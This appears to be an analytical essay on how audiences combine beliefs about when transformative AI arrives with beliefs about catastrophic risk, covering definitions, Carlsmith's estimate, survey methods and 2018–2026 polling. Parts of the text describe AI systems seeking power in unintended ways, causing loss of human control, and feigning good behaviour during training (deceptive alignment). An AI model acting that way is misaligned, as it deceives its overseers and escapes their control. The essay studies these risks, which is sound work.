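# How audiences combine beliefs about AI timelines with beliefs about catastrophic risk

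## Two beliefs about AI and four ways to combine them

Arguments about the future of artificial intelligence (AI) mostly concern how soon AI far more capable than today's will arrive and whether it could cause a catastrophe on the scale of human extinction. A person's answer to one question doesn't determine their answer to the other. Someone can expect such AI within three years and think it will be safe, or expect it in fifty years and think it will probably cause a catastrophe.

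### What counts as arrival

A person's timeline is their expectation of when AI will reach a stated level, and the level matters as much as the date. One common choice is "transformative AI", a term from the grantmaker Open Philanthropy (since renamed Coefficient Giving). The grantmaker's *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Karnofsky, 2016) defined it roughly as AI that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. Because that definition leaves a lot to judgment, Karnofsky added a more detailed test, which a system could pass in any of three ways. It could do all the work of human scientists, unaided, in developing a technology that drives such a change. It could do the work behind most of the world's full-time jobs or wages (as of 2016), at roughly the cost of hiring people. Or it could itself be the technology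 that drives the change, as with very advanced surveillance or autonomous weapons.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that matches or exceeds humans across most intellectual tasks. The term refers to breadth of ability, whereas "transformative" refers to effects, so a system that sped up science enormously but did everything else badly would be transformative without being AGI. Superintelligence means AI that greatly exceeds humans in virtually every domain.

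These terms are all imprecise, so two people who name the same year may be predicting different events. Muehlhauser (2019), in *What Open Philanthropy means by “transformative AI”*, reported that most people who encountered the definition misunderstood it. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) compared four definitions and found all of them somewhat ambiguous. Researchers disagree even about the concepts that make up AGI, "intelligence" and "generality", according to *Stop treating ‘AGI’ as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025). Some people also use a familiar term for an unusual threshold. The philosopher Toby Ord, in an interview with Wiblin (2026), reserved "transformative AI" for systems that could take over the world if they wanted to and that have doubled the speed of scientific progress.

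The meaning of "soon" also changes over time. In 2016 Karnofsky put the chance of transformative AI within 20 years at no less than 10%, and considered that high enough to help justify making AI risk a priority. Ten years later Ord gives even odds by 2038, which is now considered a fairly long timeline.

### Catastrophe, with and without an "if"

Catastrophic risk here means the chance that AI causes human extinction, permanent loss of human control, or mass death. These outcomes don't always occur together. An engineered plague might kill a billion people but leave the survivors in control, and a loss of control might not kill anyone at first. Many writers instead use the term "existential catastrophe", which *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) defines as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. These definitions all exclude job losses, fraud and inequality,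 however harmful they are.

People also state the probability of catastrophe in two ways, and they often confuse them. Conditional risk is the probability of catastrophe *if* transformative AI arrives. Overall risk is the probability of catastrophe by a given date, allowing for the chance that no such AI has arrived by then.

Carlsmith's own estimate contains both. It concerns AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, make plans, and understand what gaining power would let them do. Carlsmith gave a 65% chance that building such systems becomes possible and affordable by 2070. Five more steps follow, each assuming the ones before it:

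- developers have strong incentives to build the systems (80%);
- safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive to deploy (40%);
- some deployed systems seek power in unintended ways and do more than a trillion dollars of damage (65%);
- this grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power (40%);
- that outcome is an existential catastrophe (95%).

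Multiplying the probabilities of the five steps gives a conditional figure of about 8%. Multiplying that by the 65% gives an overall figure of about 5%, which Carlsmith later raised to more than 10%. The structure of the estimate is more useful than the result, which ranged from about 1% to about 40% when Carlsmith tried low and high inputs.

### Four combinations

Split each belief in two (soon or late, dangerous or not) and there are four positions. A sensible person could hold any of them.

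People who hold the first combination, *soon and dangerous*, see how fast AI has improved and find no reason for it to stop short of human ability. They also doubt that anyone can control the result. Developers train AI by rewarding behaviour they can measure, but they don't directly choose or understand the objectives that form inside the system, and almost any objective is easier to pursue with more power. Competition makes this worse. McAleese (2022) pointed out in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* that an unsafe superintelligence takes less work to build than a safe one, so a developer who skips the extra work may well win the race.

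People in the *late and dangerous* group accept most of that but dispute the date. They include Ord, at least by the standards of 2026, who thinks AI progress may need rare creative ideas that current systems have not shown they can produce, and that even a brilliant system might take years to learn senior-level jobs. Ord is not confident of any of this and cannot rule out transformative AI within nine months. On this view, a long timeline is no reason to relax, because extra years help only if people use them to build treaties, institutions and new safety methods, which can take many years.

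The combination that matters most in what follows is the soon-and-safe view, whose holders expect transformative AI soon and reject catastrophic risk. They might compare AI with aviation, where early aircraft crashed and engineers fixed the faults. Carlsmith, though worried, makes much of their case, arguing that ordinary testing should expose many bad systems before release, that smaller accidents should give warning before large ones, and that companies have strong reasons to avoid trillion-dollar mistakes. Carlsmith also thought it more likely than not that safe systems would not be much harder to build than tempting unsafe ones. Others are more confident that particular dangers are unlikely. David Wheaton's essay *Deceptive Alignment is <1% Likely by Default*, a prizewinner listed in Coefficient Giving's *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*, addresses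 the fear that an AI might feign good behaviour during training. That is one of several routes to catastrophe, so a low probability for it does not by itself make the total risk low.

"Safe" in this label means only safe from catastrophe. Someone who holds the soon-and-safe view may still expect mass unemployment, a lot of fraud and misuse, or a few companies owning nearly everything. There is also no agreed number that separates mild concern about catastrophe from rejection of the risk.

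People also estimate a low conditional risk for different reasons. Some think the danger was never real, while others think it is real but that somebody will deal with it in time. The second group is counting on other people's safety work. McAleese noted that Ord had already assumed serious efforts at prevention in his earlier estimate of a 10% chance of existential catastrophe from AI this century, and that the figure would probably be far higher without those efforts.

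The last combination is *late and not dangerous*. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that AI is enormously important in the way electricity and the internet are, but is nothing like a new species. Someone with this view can accept that AI will speed up drug discovery and still point out that clinical trials take years. If change comes at that pace, society has time to notice harms and respond to them.

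Where those two writers fit now depends on the definition of arrival. In a later essay, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, they and a co-author expect AI's capabilities to keep improving quickly, and think human and organisational change will set the pace of its effects. Date transformative AI by what systems can do and the three may belong with "soon". Date it by what has happened to society and they belong with "late". (Their essay has its own two-by-two chart, but with different axes: how seriously a person takes AI's potential, and how seriously they take the obstacles between a capability and its effects.)

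A weaker form of the late-and-not-dangerous view rests only on timing. Karnofsky quoted the AI researcher Andrew Ng, who likened working to stop AI "turning evil" to working on overpopulation on Mars. Ng said AI might turn evil in hundreds or thousands of years, but that this was too far off to work on productively. The distance of AI is no reason to think conditional risk is low, and people who are calm only because AI is distant lose their reason for calm as soon as it looks near.

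Positions in public debate do not always fit these four combinations. *The “public debate” about AI is confusing for the general public* (2023), an essay on the forum LessWrong, described three camps: "doomers", who expect AGI soon and fear extinction; "boosters", who expect it soon and do not fear extinction; and "realists", who doubt it is near and worry about jobs, disinformation and the power of large companies. None of these camps covers people who, like Ord, expect AGI late and think it dangerous. The scheme also misplaces some people. The essay put the AI researcher Yann LeCun among the boosters, but a reader commented that LeCun thought AGI was a long way off. Another reader pointed out that the heads of the big AI companies call AI very risky but build it anyway, so their actions might wrongly suggest that they expect AGI soon and think it safe.

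### How the two beliefs multiply

The two beliefs combine, to a first approximation, by multiplication:

overall risk by a date ≈ probability that transformative AI arrives by then × conditional risk

Suppose two people read the same news and both raise their probability of arrival by a given date from 20% to 80%. One puts the conditional risk at 30%, the other at 1%.

| Chance of arrival by the date | Overall risk if conditional risk is 1% | Overall risk if conditional risk is 30% |
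|---|---|---|
| 20% (late) | 0.2% | 6% |
| 80% (soon) | 0.8% | 24% |

The risk quadruples for both people. The first person's estimate rises from 6% to 24%, while the second person's rises only from 0.2% to 0.8%, so the second can reasonably carry on as before. More news about timelines won't bring them together, because they never disagreed about timing. A short timeline is also a poor guide to how worried somebody is. Someone who expects AI late but thinks it dangerous sees a 6% overall risk, more than seven times the 0.8% seen by someone who expects it soon but thinks it safe.

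The formula is approximate because it leaves out catastrophes caused by AI below the transformative level and ignores any delay between arrival and disaster. More importantly, it treats conditional risk as fixed, when that risk may depend on the arrival date. McAleese guessed, very tentatively, that a superintelligence created in 2022 would carry a 50% risk, and that each further year of safety research would lower it by about one percentage point. Arrival in 2030 would then carry a 42% risk, and arrival in 2060 only 12%. For anyone who shares this view, news of an earlier arrival raises both factors in the formula. If it moved the first person's conditional risk from 30% to 40%, their overall risk would be 32% instead of 24%. Such news should also worry soon-and-safe people who are counting on safety work to finish in time.

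Multiplying the two probabilities also loses information. An overall risk of 5% could come from a 10% chance of arrival and a 50% conditional risk, or from a 100% chance of arrival and a 5% conditional risk, which are very different beliefs. Open Philanthropy (2023), announcing its essay contest, kept the questions separate. Its judges put the probability of AGI by 2043 at about 10% to 45%, and the probability of existential catastrophe, given AGI by 2070, at about 5% to 50%. These figures shouldn't be multiplied because the dates differ. The ranges also don't show whether the judge with the highest estimate on the first question had the highest on the second. That requires the joint distribution, meaning the share of people who hold each combination of beliefs.

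### Expecting AI and wanting it

A desired timeline is the date by which a person wants AI built, and it is easy to mistake for a prediction. McAleese complained that most earlier research tried to predict when superintelligence would arrive, as if the date were fixed, and paid less attention to which date would be best.

People's expectations and fears about AI don't reveal what they want done about it. Ord expects transformative AI around 2038 and wants a moratorium on superintelligence until society finds a compelling case for lifting it. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, accepts that the risk may be high and still leans towards building it fairly soon. Bostrom's simplest calculation assumes that people alive today have 40 years left on average, and would have about 1,400 if superintelligence arrived safely and defeated ageing. Launching at once then gives them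 more expected years of life than never launching if (1 − risk) × 1,400 is greater than 40, which is true for any risk of immediate universal death below about 97%. When Bostrom adds the option of waiting while safety improves, the best delay is usually a few years at most, unless the starting risk is very high and safety work is slow.

This counts only people already alive and gives no weight to the future generations that extinction would prevent. Bostrom warned in a note to *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that other important factors would affect which timeline is best all things considered. The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, called the case for acceleration abhorrent in present circumstances. They disagree about what we should want, and asking survey respondents only "when will it come?" would miss that disagreement. Asking only "should we slow down?" would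 not distinguish people who fear extinction from people who fear for their jobs.

It matters who holds each combination because different groups can act on it in different ways. Members of the public can vote and support or resist regulation. Researchers and forecasters choose which problems to study and produce the estimates that others quote. The people who build, fund or govern AI can act on a belief directly, with a training run, a grant or a law. Karnofsky warned in *Spreading messages to help with the most important century* that listeners find "powerful soon" easier to accept than "dangerous". If so, listeners might easily settle on the soon-and-safe view. A view can be common, and even mistaken, without doing much harm, so we also need to know whether this one raises the danger from AI, lowers it or makes little difference.

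## How surveys measure the two beliefs together

If a poll reports only how many people expect transformative AI soon and how many fear a catastrophe, a reader can't work out how many expect it soon and think it will be safe. In the same way, if 40% of a town owns a dog and 30% owns a cat, the share that owns both could be anything from none to 30%.

What the reader can work out is a range. If a share *p* holds one belief and a share *q* holds the other, then

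max(0, p + q − 1) ≤ share holding both ≤ min(p, q)

The share of people who hold both beliefs can't be larger than the share who hold the less common one, which sets the upper limit. The lower limit is above zero only when the two shares add up to more than 100%. If 70% hold one belief and 60% hold the other, the shares add up to 130%, so at least 30% must hold both. Statisticians call these limits the Fréchet bounds. They narrow the possible overlap a lot when nearly everyone holds both beliefs, but very little when only a minority holds each.

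### A Swedish survey with both questions

Fors Connolly, Hjerm and Kalucza (2025), in *When Will AI Transform Society?*, surveyed the same people about both subjects. Between June and October 2024 they invited a random sample of 4,046 Swedish adults, and 1,026 completed the survey. They first asked whether AI will lead to computers or robots that can do all types of jobs as well as humans ("all-jobs AI"), and then whether it will lead to superintelligent machines that humans can't control. Anyone who answered "will" then picked a time frame, from under one year to over 20 years.

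All-jobs AI got 28.4% and uncontrollable superintelligence got 33.9%. The paper doesn't give the number of people behind each pair of answers, and very different populations would produce the same two figures:

| Respondents who expect | Greatest overlap | Beliefs unrelated | No overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 28.4% | 9.6% | 0% |
| All-jobs AI only | 0% | 18.8% | 28.4% |
| Uncontrollable superintelligence only | 5.5% | 24.3% | 33.9% |
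| Neither | 66.1% | 47.3% | 37.7% |

The share expecting all-jobs AI without uncontrollable superintelligence could therefore be anything from 0 to 28.4%. The 28.4% includes people who think all-jobs AI is decades off. Only 13.1% expect it within ten years, so the share expecting it that soon without uncontrollable superintelligence is between 0 and 13.1%.

Among people who gave dates for both all-jobs AI and uncontrollable superintelligence, the dates had a correlation of 0.70 (where 1 would be perfect agreement in ranking), so people who expected the first early tended to expect the second early too. This rules out the "no overlap" column, since some people must have dated both. The correlation provides no information about the soon-and-safe view, though, because it excludes anyone who answered "will not" on superintelligence. Some of the agreement may also come from a habit of giving early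 or late dates in general, since the dates for every pair of developments in the survey were positively correlated, even those for medical breakthroughs and mass unemployment (0.37).

Missing answers make both percentages uncertain. The 28.4% for all-jobs AI comes from 938 people and the 33.9% for superintelligence from 937. Fors Connolly and colleagues counted only people who answered "will not" or who answered "will" and gave a date, so they excluded anyone who answered "will" but skipped the date. If all 88 people missing from the jobs question had answered "will" without giving a date, the share expecting all-jobs AI would be 34.5%. If all 88 would have answered "will not", it would be 25.9%. For superintelligence, the range is 31.0% to 39.7%.

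For the same reason, the 5.5% minimum in the table is less certain than it looks. About 318 people gave a date for uncontrollable superintelligence and about 266 gave one for all-jobs AI, a difference of 52. All 52 could be among the 88 people who gave no usable answer about jobs, in which case it's possible that nobody said "will" to one and "will not" to the other. The minimum holds if the same people gave no usable answer to both questions. That seems plausible for neighbouring questions, but the paper doesn't report it.

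If the floor holds, at least one in six of the people who expect uncontrollable superintelligence don't expect AI to match humans at all jobs, which is strange if superintelligence means greatly exceeding humans at almost everything. "All types of jobs" includes priests and hairdressers, though, and a person could believe that AI will outwit every government but not match humans in those jobs. Some people may also have ticked "will" to register that uncontrollable machines sound frightening. The questionnaire offered only "will" and "will not", so people who had never thought about the question had to pick one or leave it blank. Fors Connolly and colleagues say it is unclear how informed such guesses are. Probably all of these things happened, and it would be a mistake to treat each answer as a worked-out forecast.

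The yes-or-no format also makes it harder to identify people who think advanced AI is coming soon and will be safe. Someone who gives uncontrollable superintelligence a 30% chance should tick "will not", since it probably won't happen, but that doesn't mean they reject catastrophic risk. Even a complete cross-tabulation of timeline and risk answers would therefore put some worried people in the "safe" column.

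### Why the Swedish "optimists" are not the soon-and-safe group

Fors Connolly and colleagues looked for combinations of beliefs using a method called latent class analysis. It assumes that a population contains a few hidden groups whose members tend to answer alike. The analyst doesn't define the groups in advance.

1. The researchers took five yes-or-no questions: whether AI will bring mass unemployment, a worse democracy, better living standards, major medical advances and uncontrollable superintelligence. Five such questions allow 32 different sets of answers, and the data are the number of people who gave each set.
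2. They assumed a number of groups. Each group has a size, and a probability of "yes" for each question. Within a group, the answer to one question carries no information about the answer to another.
3. Software searched for the sizes and probabilities that best reproduce the 32 counts. It started from 20 random points, because a single search can get stuck on a mediocre solution.
4. They repeated this for two, three, four and five groups. More groups always fit at least as well, so they used scores that penalise complexity. One score favoured three groups and another favoured four. They chose three, partly because three were easier to interpret.
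5. They placed each respondent in the group most likely to have produced that person's answers.

The three groups looked like this:

| Probability of expecting | Optimists (46.7%) | Ambivalents (42.2%) | Sceptics (11.2%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical advances | 96% | 81% | 33% |
| Better living standards | 60% | 30% | 0% |
| Mass unemployment | 21% | 70% | 8% |
| Worse democracy | 14% | 69% | 28% |
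| Uncontrollable superintelligence | 11% | 65% | low |

To see how the last step works, take someone who expects the two good outcomes and none of the bad ones. The chance that a random respondent is an optimist *and* gives those answers is the group's size times the probability of each answer:

0.467 × 0.96 × 0.60 × 0.79 × 0.86 × 0.89 ≈ 0.16

The same calculation gives about 0.003 for an ambivalent and zero for a sceptic, since no sceptic expects better living standards. This person is an optimist with about 98% probability. Other people are much harder to classify. Someone who expects medical advances and uncontrollable superintelligence, but nothing else on the list, is almost as likely to be an optimist as an ambivalent.

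The researchers classed 46.7% of respondents as optimists without using the question about AI doing all jobs, which they excluded on the grounds that human-level AI is neither good nor bad in itself. They also left out the dates respondents gave. An optimist might therefore expect all-jobs AI in five years or never, so the 46.7% is not the share who expect AI to be both soon and safe. Only 13.1% of respondents expected all-jobs AI within ten years, so even if all of them were optimists, they would make up only about 28% of that group. Most Swedish optimists expect AI to improve medicine but don't expect it to do all jobs soon. About one optimist in nine expects uncontrollable superintelligence, so not everyone in the group expects AI to be safe.

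### How wording moves the answers

A published cross-tabulation would still depend on the wording of its questions. The best evidence on this comes from a survey that AI Impacts ran in October 2023 of 2,778 researchers who had recently published at leading AI venues. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports the full results. The forecasts are now out of date (the main one had moved 13 years closer since the 2022 survey), but the effects of wording are still instructive. AI Impacts randomly assigned participants different versions of a question, so a large gap between versions comes from the wording and not from the people.

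Some participants estimated when unaided machines could do every *task* better and more cheaply than human workers, which the survey called high-level machine intelligence. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance of this by 2047. Others estimated when machines could do every *occupation* better and more cheaply, which the survey called full automation of labour, and the combined forecast gave a 50% chance of that by 2116. The two dates were 69 years apart, though they ought to be close, since an occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks.

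Nobody knows why, but in the preprint of the same paper, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) listed several possible reasons. The question about tasks included the assumption that science continues without major disruption, and the one about occupations didn't. People answering about occupations had first considered particular jobs, such as surgeon and truck driver, which might have made automation seem harder. They might also have pictured physical work, or imagined employers adopting the machines, although the instructions were to consider only whether it was feasible. The Swedish question was also about jobs, and Fors Connolly and colleagues suspected that this made their respondents more sceptical.

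The answer format also affected the forecasts. Half of the researchers said how many years it would take for the chance of machine intelligence to reach 10%, 50% and 90%. The other half gave the chance that it would arrive within 10, 20 and 40 years. The 50% point was 17 years away in the first format and 34 years away in the second. If "soon" meant within 20 years, the typical forecast would be "soon" in the first format and "late" in the second.

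The questions about catastrophe also came in several versions:

| What participants estimated | Median | Mean | Gave at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely bad long-run outcome (e.g. human extinction), assuming high-level machine intelligence exists | 5% | 9% | 38% |
| AI advances cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 5% | 16% | 47% |
| Human inability to control advanced AI causes the same | 10% | 19% | 51% |
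| AI advances cause the same within 100 years | 5% | 14% | 41% |

Grace and colleagues called these answers mostly consistent, and they are compared with the answers about timelines. But the median probability for extinction from losing control of AI was twice the median for extinction from AI advances in general, even though the first is one case of the second and so can't be more probable. Perhaps respondents gave the higher number because naming a mechanism makes a disaster easier to imagine.

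A second oddity is that the average overall risk within 100 years (14%) was higher than the average conditional risk (9%), which comes from the question that assumes machine intelligence exists. Overall risk, which the other questions measure, should normally be lower. The two averages may not strictly contradict each other, because AI less capable than that might cause the catastrophe, and because the conditional question made people divide 100% among five outcomes from extremely good to extremely bad. Still, subtracting or multiplying these averages would give meaningless results.

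The survey's published appendices compare timelines by region, experience and number of citations, and risk by region, seniority, type of employer and how much thought people had given the subject, but they never compare timelines with risk. The closest evidence is a regional pattern. Researchers who had studied in Asia as undergraduates expected high-level machine intelligence about 11 years earlier than others, and gave a median of 10% for extinction or disempowerment, against 5% among those from Europe and North America. This difference between groups doesn't show that the individuals with the shortest timelines gave the highest risks.

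Anyone could make the table, because Grace and colleagues put the anonymised responses online. The survey produced 1,714 usable timelines for high-level machine intelligence, and 2,704 people answered the conditional question about its outcome. At least 1,640 of the 2,778 participants did both, by the lower bound given at the start of this section. Ideally, there would be a separate table for each format of the timeline question.

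### Percentages and odds

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how people predict rare events, found a far larger wording effect. In its survey of 912 college graduates, the median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100, from any cause, was 5%. In a follow-up with the same sample, the institute first gave examples of improbable events, such as a lightning strike, and asked people to answer in the form "1 in X". The median fell to 1 in 15 million, 750,000 times smaller. Grace and colleagues reported a gap of nearly six orders of magnitude for risks from AI specifically.

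The follow-up changed both the examples and the form of the answer, so we can't tell which change caused the difference. Nor can we tell which result is closer to what people believe. Someone filling in a percentage may think 1% is the lowest reasonable answer, while someone who has just read about lightning strikes may feel they should give very long odds. If rejecting catastrophic risk means giving it less than a 1% chance, the typical graduate would count as worried in the percentage format but as unworried, by an enormous margin, in the odds format.

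Experts may be less easily moved. In the discussion under *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the institute's post about its results, a staff member speaking personally admitted to surprise at the size of the effect. The staff member thought it had probably affected the institute's forecasters and experts less, since the forecasters were more used to probabilities and most of the experts had already considered their views. This is a reasonable guess, but the institute hadn't tested it on them. (Critics later objected to the wording of questions for LEAP, the institute's expert panel.)

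### Does the question presuppose the danger?

Some AI researchers object to these questions altogether. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take the 2023 survey after reading it. According to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he thought many of the questions took the perspective of people who already fear extinction. Some required respondents to assume that high-level machine intelligence will be built, which not every researcher accepts, and Dietterich argued that almost any answer could then support an alarming conclusion. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher who took part and regretted it, complained that the questions included no mechanism for extinction and were vague about what the AI could do.

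Katja Grace, who led the survey, told Scientific American that it was important to find out whether most AI researchers consider existential risk a concern, and that at least one survey should do so. AI Impacts later gave a fuller reply in an *FAQ* about its methods. The invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", and 95% of those who answered any question finished the survey, so few people quit when extinction came up. Participants who had given little or no thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines had the same 5% median as everyone else, which makes it hard to attribute the result to a few people who were already very worried.

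That is a good answer to the charge that worried people flooded the survey, but a weaker one to the charge that unworried people stayed away, as Dietterich did. AI Impacts mentioned a tiny informal poll suggesting that perhaps 10% of non-respondents declined because of their opinions, but judged this unlikely and its effect small in any case. Only 15% of those contacted took part, so 10% of the rest would be nearly 1,600 people, more than half the number who responded. If all of them would have given very low estimates, including them would move the median down to about the 22nd percentile of the answers AI Impacts collected. The 10% may well be far too high, but in this worst case the effect wouldn't be small.

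Respondents who didn't believe it would happen could answer "never" to the survey's timeline question. Asking them to suppose that it does happen is the only way to learn what they think about conditional risk, which a low overall figure can't reveal. So Dietterich's objection seems mistaken about asking the conditional question, but right that a headline can later drop the "if". The experiment with odds also gives the objection some support, despite the low drop-out, because people who willingly answer a question may still base their number on how it is asked.

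### What a good measure needs

To count people who expect advanced AI soon and consider it safe, a survey would have to ask the same respondents about both timing and risk. It would describe a level of AI and ask when they expect it, allowing "never" and "don't know" as answers. Then it would ask everyone, including those who said "never", how likely a stated catastrophe would be *if* that AI existed. Respondents should answer with a probability, because those who say a catastrophe "will not" happen may be seriously worried about it or not worried at all. Random halves of the sample could get different wordings to show how much the result depends on the wording.

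The researchers would then have to publish the cross-tabulation with the number of people in each cell, which could be small. About 123 people in the Swedish survey expected all-jobs AI within ten years. For a group of that size, an estimate of the share who reject catastrophic risk has a margin of error of about nine percentage points. Careless answers also distort small cells more. If everybody who expected all-jobs AI also expected uncontrollable superintelligence, but one in ten of them ticked the wrong box on the superintelligence question, nearly 3% of the whole sample would wrongly appear to expect all-jobs AI without uncontrollable superintelligence.

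## What the public expects, fears and wants done

Pollsters have often asked people when advanced AI will arrive, whether it will do harm and what governments should do about it, but they have hardly ever published comparisons of how the same people answered all three questions.

### The 2018 baseline

The usual starting point is a survey of 2,000 American adults that Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe ran in 2018, four years before ChatGPT. It asked about "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that do almost all economically relevant tasks better than the median human. *High-level machine intelligence*, published by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), reports that the median respondent gave a 54% chance that such machines would exist by 2028, 70% by 2038 and 88% by 2068. AI researchers surveyed two years earlier had given a 50% chance by 2061. The researchers were working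 from a stricter definition, but GovAI doubted that this explained the gap, partly because a 2017 pilot with different wording had also produced early dates.

These Americans seem to expect much faster AI progress than Swedes did in 2024, when only 13.1% expected AI to do all types of jobs within ten years. Some of the difference may be national temperament, and some may come from the survey methods, since the Americans gave probabilities instead of a yes or no and judged tasks rather than jobs.

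The survey then asked people to suppose that high-level machine intelligence could be developed one day, and to choose its overall long-term effect on humanity. About a third (34%) expected harm on balance, including 12% who chose "extremely bad", an option that mentioned possible human extinction. Just over a quarter expected a good outcome, and 18% didn't know. 31% supported building it, 27% opposed it, and most of the rest were neutral.

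The correlation between how good or bad people expected AI to be and their support for developing it was 0.69, which is high for an opinion survey. Expected outcome accounts for nearly half of the variation in support (0.69² ≈ 0.48), but the correlation can't show which comes first. Someone might oppose AI because they expect it to go badly, or might expect it to go badly because they dislike the companies that make it.

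The 0.69 correlation also doesn't reflect when respondents expected the technology to arrive. It doesn't fully capture their beliefs about catastrophic risk either, because they picked a single outcome, and someone who saw a 10% chance of extinction could reasonably have answered "good".

The published figures allow a rough estimate of how many respondents hold the soon-and-safe view. At least half gave a chance of 54% or more by 2028, and 88% did not choose "extremely bad". Those shares add up to 138%, so at least 38% of respondents did both. But the 88% includes people who didn't know and the 22% who expected milder harm. If "safe" means expecting a good outcome, the group could be between zero and just over a quarter of the sample.

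### Short timelines and a lot of worry

The most useful later series is the Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience survey (AIMS), run by the Sentience Institute, a research nonprofit. In 2023 its median respondent expected artificial general intelligence in two years, and both human-level AI and superintelligence in five. The survey didn't define these terms, so respondents had to rely on their own interpretations. According to a Sentience Institute summary, 10% believed that ChatGPT was already sentient. Someone who took "general intelligence" to mean a good chatbot could answer "two years" without forecasting transformative AI.

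Worry was widespread too. Nearly half (48%) agreed that AI is likely to cause human extinction, 63% supported a ban on AI smarter than humans, and 69% supported a six-month pause. These numbers are probably a bit too high, because some people agree with whatever statement they see. For example, 71% agreed with a statement supporting government regulation that slows AI down, and 37% agreed with a statement opposing it. Those figures add up to 108%, so at least 8% of respondents agreed with both.

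Later results are similar. Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis (2026), in *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes*, report that in the late 2024 wave the public still expected general intelligence and superintelligence within two to five years. Their main finding is that participants recruited through Prolific, a website many academics use to find participants, saw less risk in AI than a nationally representative sample did, even after adjusting for demographics. Of the Prolific sample, 57% wanted to ban sentient AI, compared with 66% of the representative sample. Studies that recruit from Prolific may therefore understate public concern about AI. Pauketat (2026), in *2025 End of Year Summary*, mentions that the institute ran another wave in 2025 but gives no results.

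In early 2025, the think tank Rethink Priorities surveyed about 5,600 American adults, half of whom rated several positions on AI from −3 (disagreement) to +3 (agreement). The position that AI development should speed up to gain the benefits, rather than focus on the risks, averaged −0.3. The claim that AI poses significant danger averaged 1.2, and a statement about biased algorithms and privacy averaged 1.4. A 2024 wave of the survey gave almost the same results.

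People who agreed with one worried statement tended to agree with the others, and to disagree with acceleration. The typical American seems to worry about both extinction and biased algorithms, although in public debate people focused on one often treat those focused on the other as rivals. This pattern makes it harder to identify a soon-and-safe group whose members dismiss extinction but fear lesser harms, though such people certainly exist.

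In the same Rethink Priorities survey, 56% of adults worried about AI's effects "only a little bit" or "not at all". The Argument, a magazine, polled 3,008 registered voters in May and June 2026. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reported that 27% thought AI would probably drive humanity extinct, but only 6% of all voters named AI as one of their top two issues.

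Pollsters rarely publish how answers to different questions overlap, but one reported that 25% of voters expected extinction and did not rank AI as a top issue. That leaves about 2% who expected extinction and did rank AI as a top issue, or roughly one in fourteen of those who expected extinction. The rate among other voters was about one in eighteen, and the difference could be due to rounding. Voters who expected extinction were therefore hardly more likely to call AI a priority. They may see extinction as remote in time or think politicians can't prevent it, or they may have chosen "likely" without much thought. A question about timelines would have helped to separate these explanations.

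### The polls of September 2026

In September 2026, public warnings from current and former employees of the AI company Anthropic made headlines, and the heads of several AI companies called for slower development. Pollsters began surveying the public almost immediately.

Public First, a research firm, surveyed 2,064 American adults for Politico between 13 and 15 September. According to The Blaze's *Most think AI could do this to humanity* (2026), 17% thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one, so 63% saw at least a moderate risk. More respondents preferred to pause AI development (48%) than to continue it (31%). Donald Trump's 2024 voters favoured a pause by 44% to 40%, and Kamala Harris's by 58% to 28%.

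At least 15% of Americans saw at least a moderate risk of destruction but didn't choose a pause, since 63% saw that much risk and only 48% wanted a pause. The wording may have put some of them off. As the Romanian broadcaster Digi24's *Panica legată de Inteligența Artificială se răspândește la nivel global* described it, the option to pause included the claim that AI is already good enough, and the option to continue included a promise of significant benefits. Neither option fully matched the views of someone who thinks today's AI is far from good enough but fears what comes next.

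Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September, asked how concerned people were that future AI could threaten human survival, not how large they thought the risk was. 73% were very or somewhat concerned, and 25% were not so concerned or not concerned at all. 30% wanted AI companies to stop developing powerful systems until somebody can evaluate their safety, and another 47% wanted them to slow down.

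In a third poll, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), a YouGov survey of 2,051 adults from 16 to 18 September, very few people wanted to stop AI completely. This needn't conflict with the support another poll found for stopping until a safety check, which is a much milder proposal than stopping for good. Both polls found that slowing down was popular.

CBS News also found that most Americans think the US must develop AI faster than China does. People can want this and still want to slow down if they imagine China slowing down too, or think the American lead is large enough to give up some of it. I suspect it's more likely that they answer each question separately and never have to choose between the two goals.

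People give competition with China less weight when polls ask them to rank the goals or choose between them. In an October poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC, about eight in ten adults called it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, while slightly less than half said the same of competing with China, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). Public First asked people in six Western countries directly about the trade-off, and in several of them a majority accepted falling behind if that meant safer development, as Digi24 reported. Trump voters were less willing to accept this. Nearly half said the US must not fall behind even if staying ahead means taking risks, according to Irtafax's *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати* (2026), a Ukrainian report on the same poll.

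None of the published results from these polls breaks down fear or policy views by timeline. The closest item is in Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an earlier poll from March, in which a slight majority said AI was developing faster than they had expected. This measures surprise, not how soon people expect transformative AI. Someone who used to think it was more than a century away and now expects it in fifty years would say yes, while someone who always expected it in 2027 would say no.

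Questions about pace don't measure expected timelines either. In the October poll, 64% said AI was developing too fast and 8% too slowly, but those answers reflect how fast people want AI to develop.

### Do unworried people still want rules?

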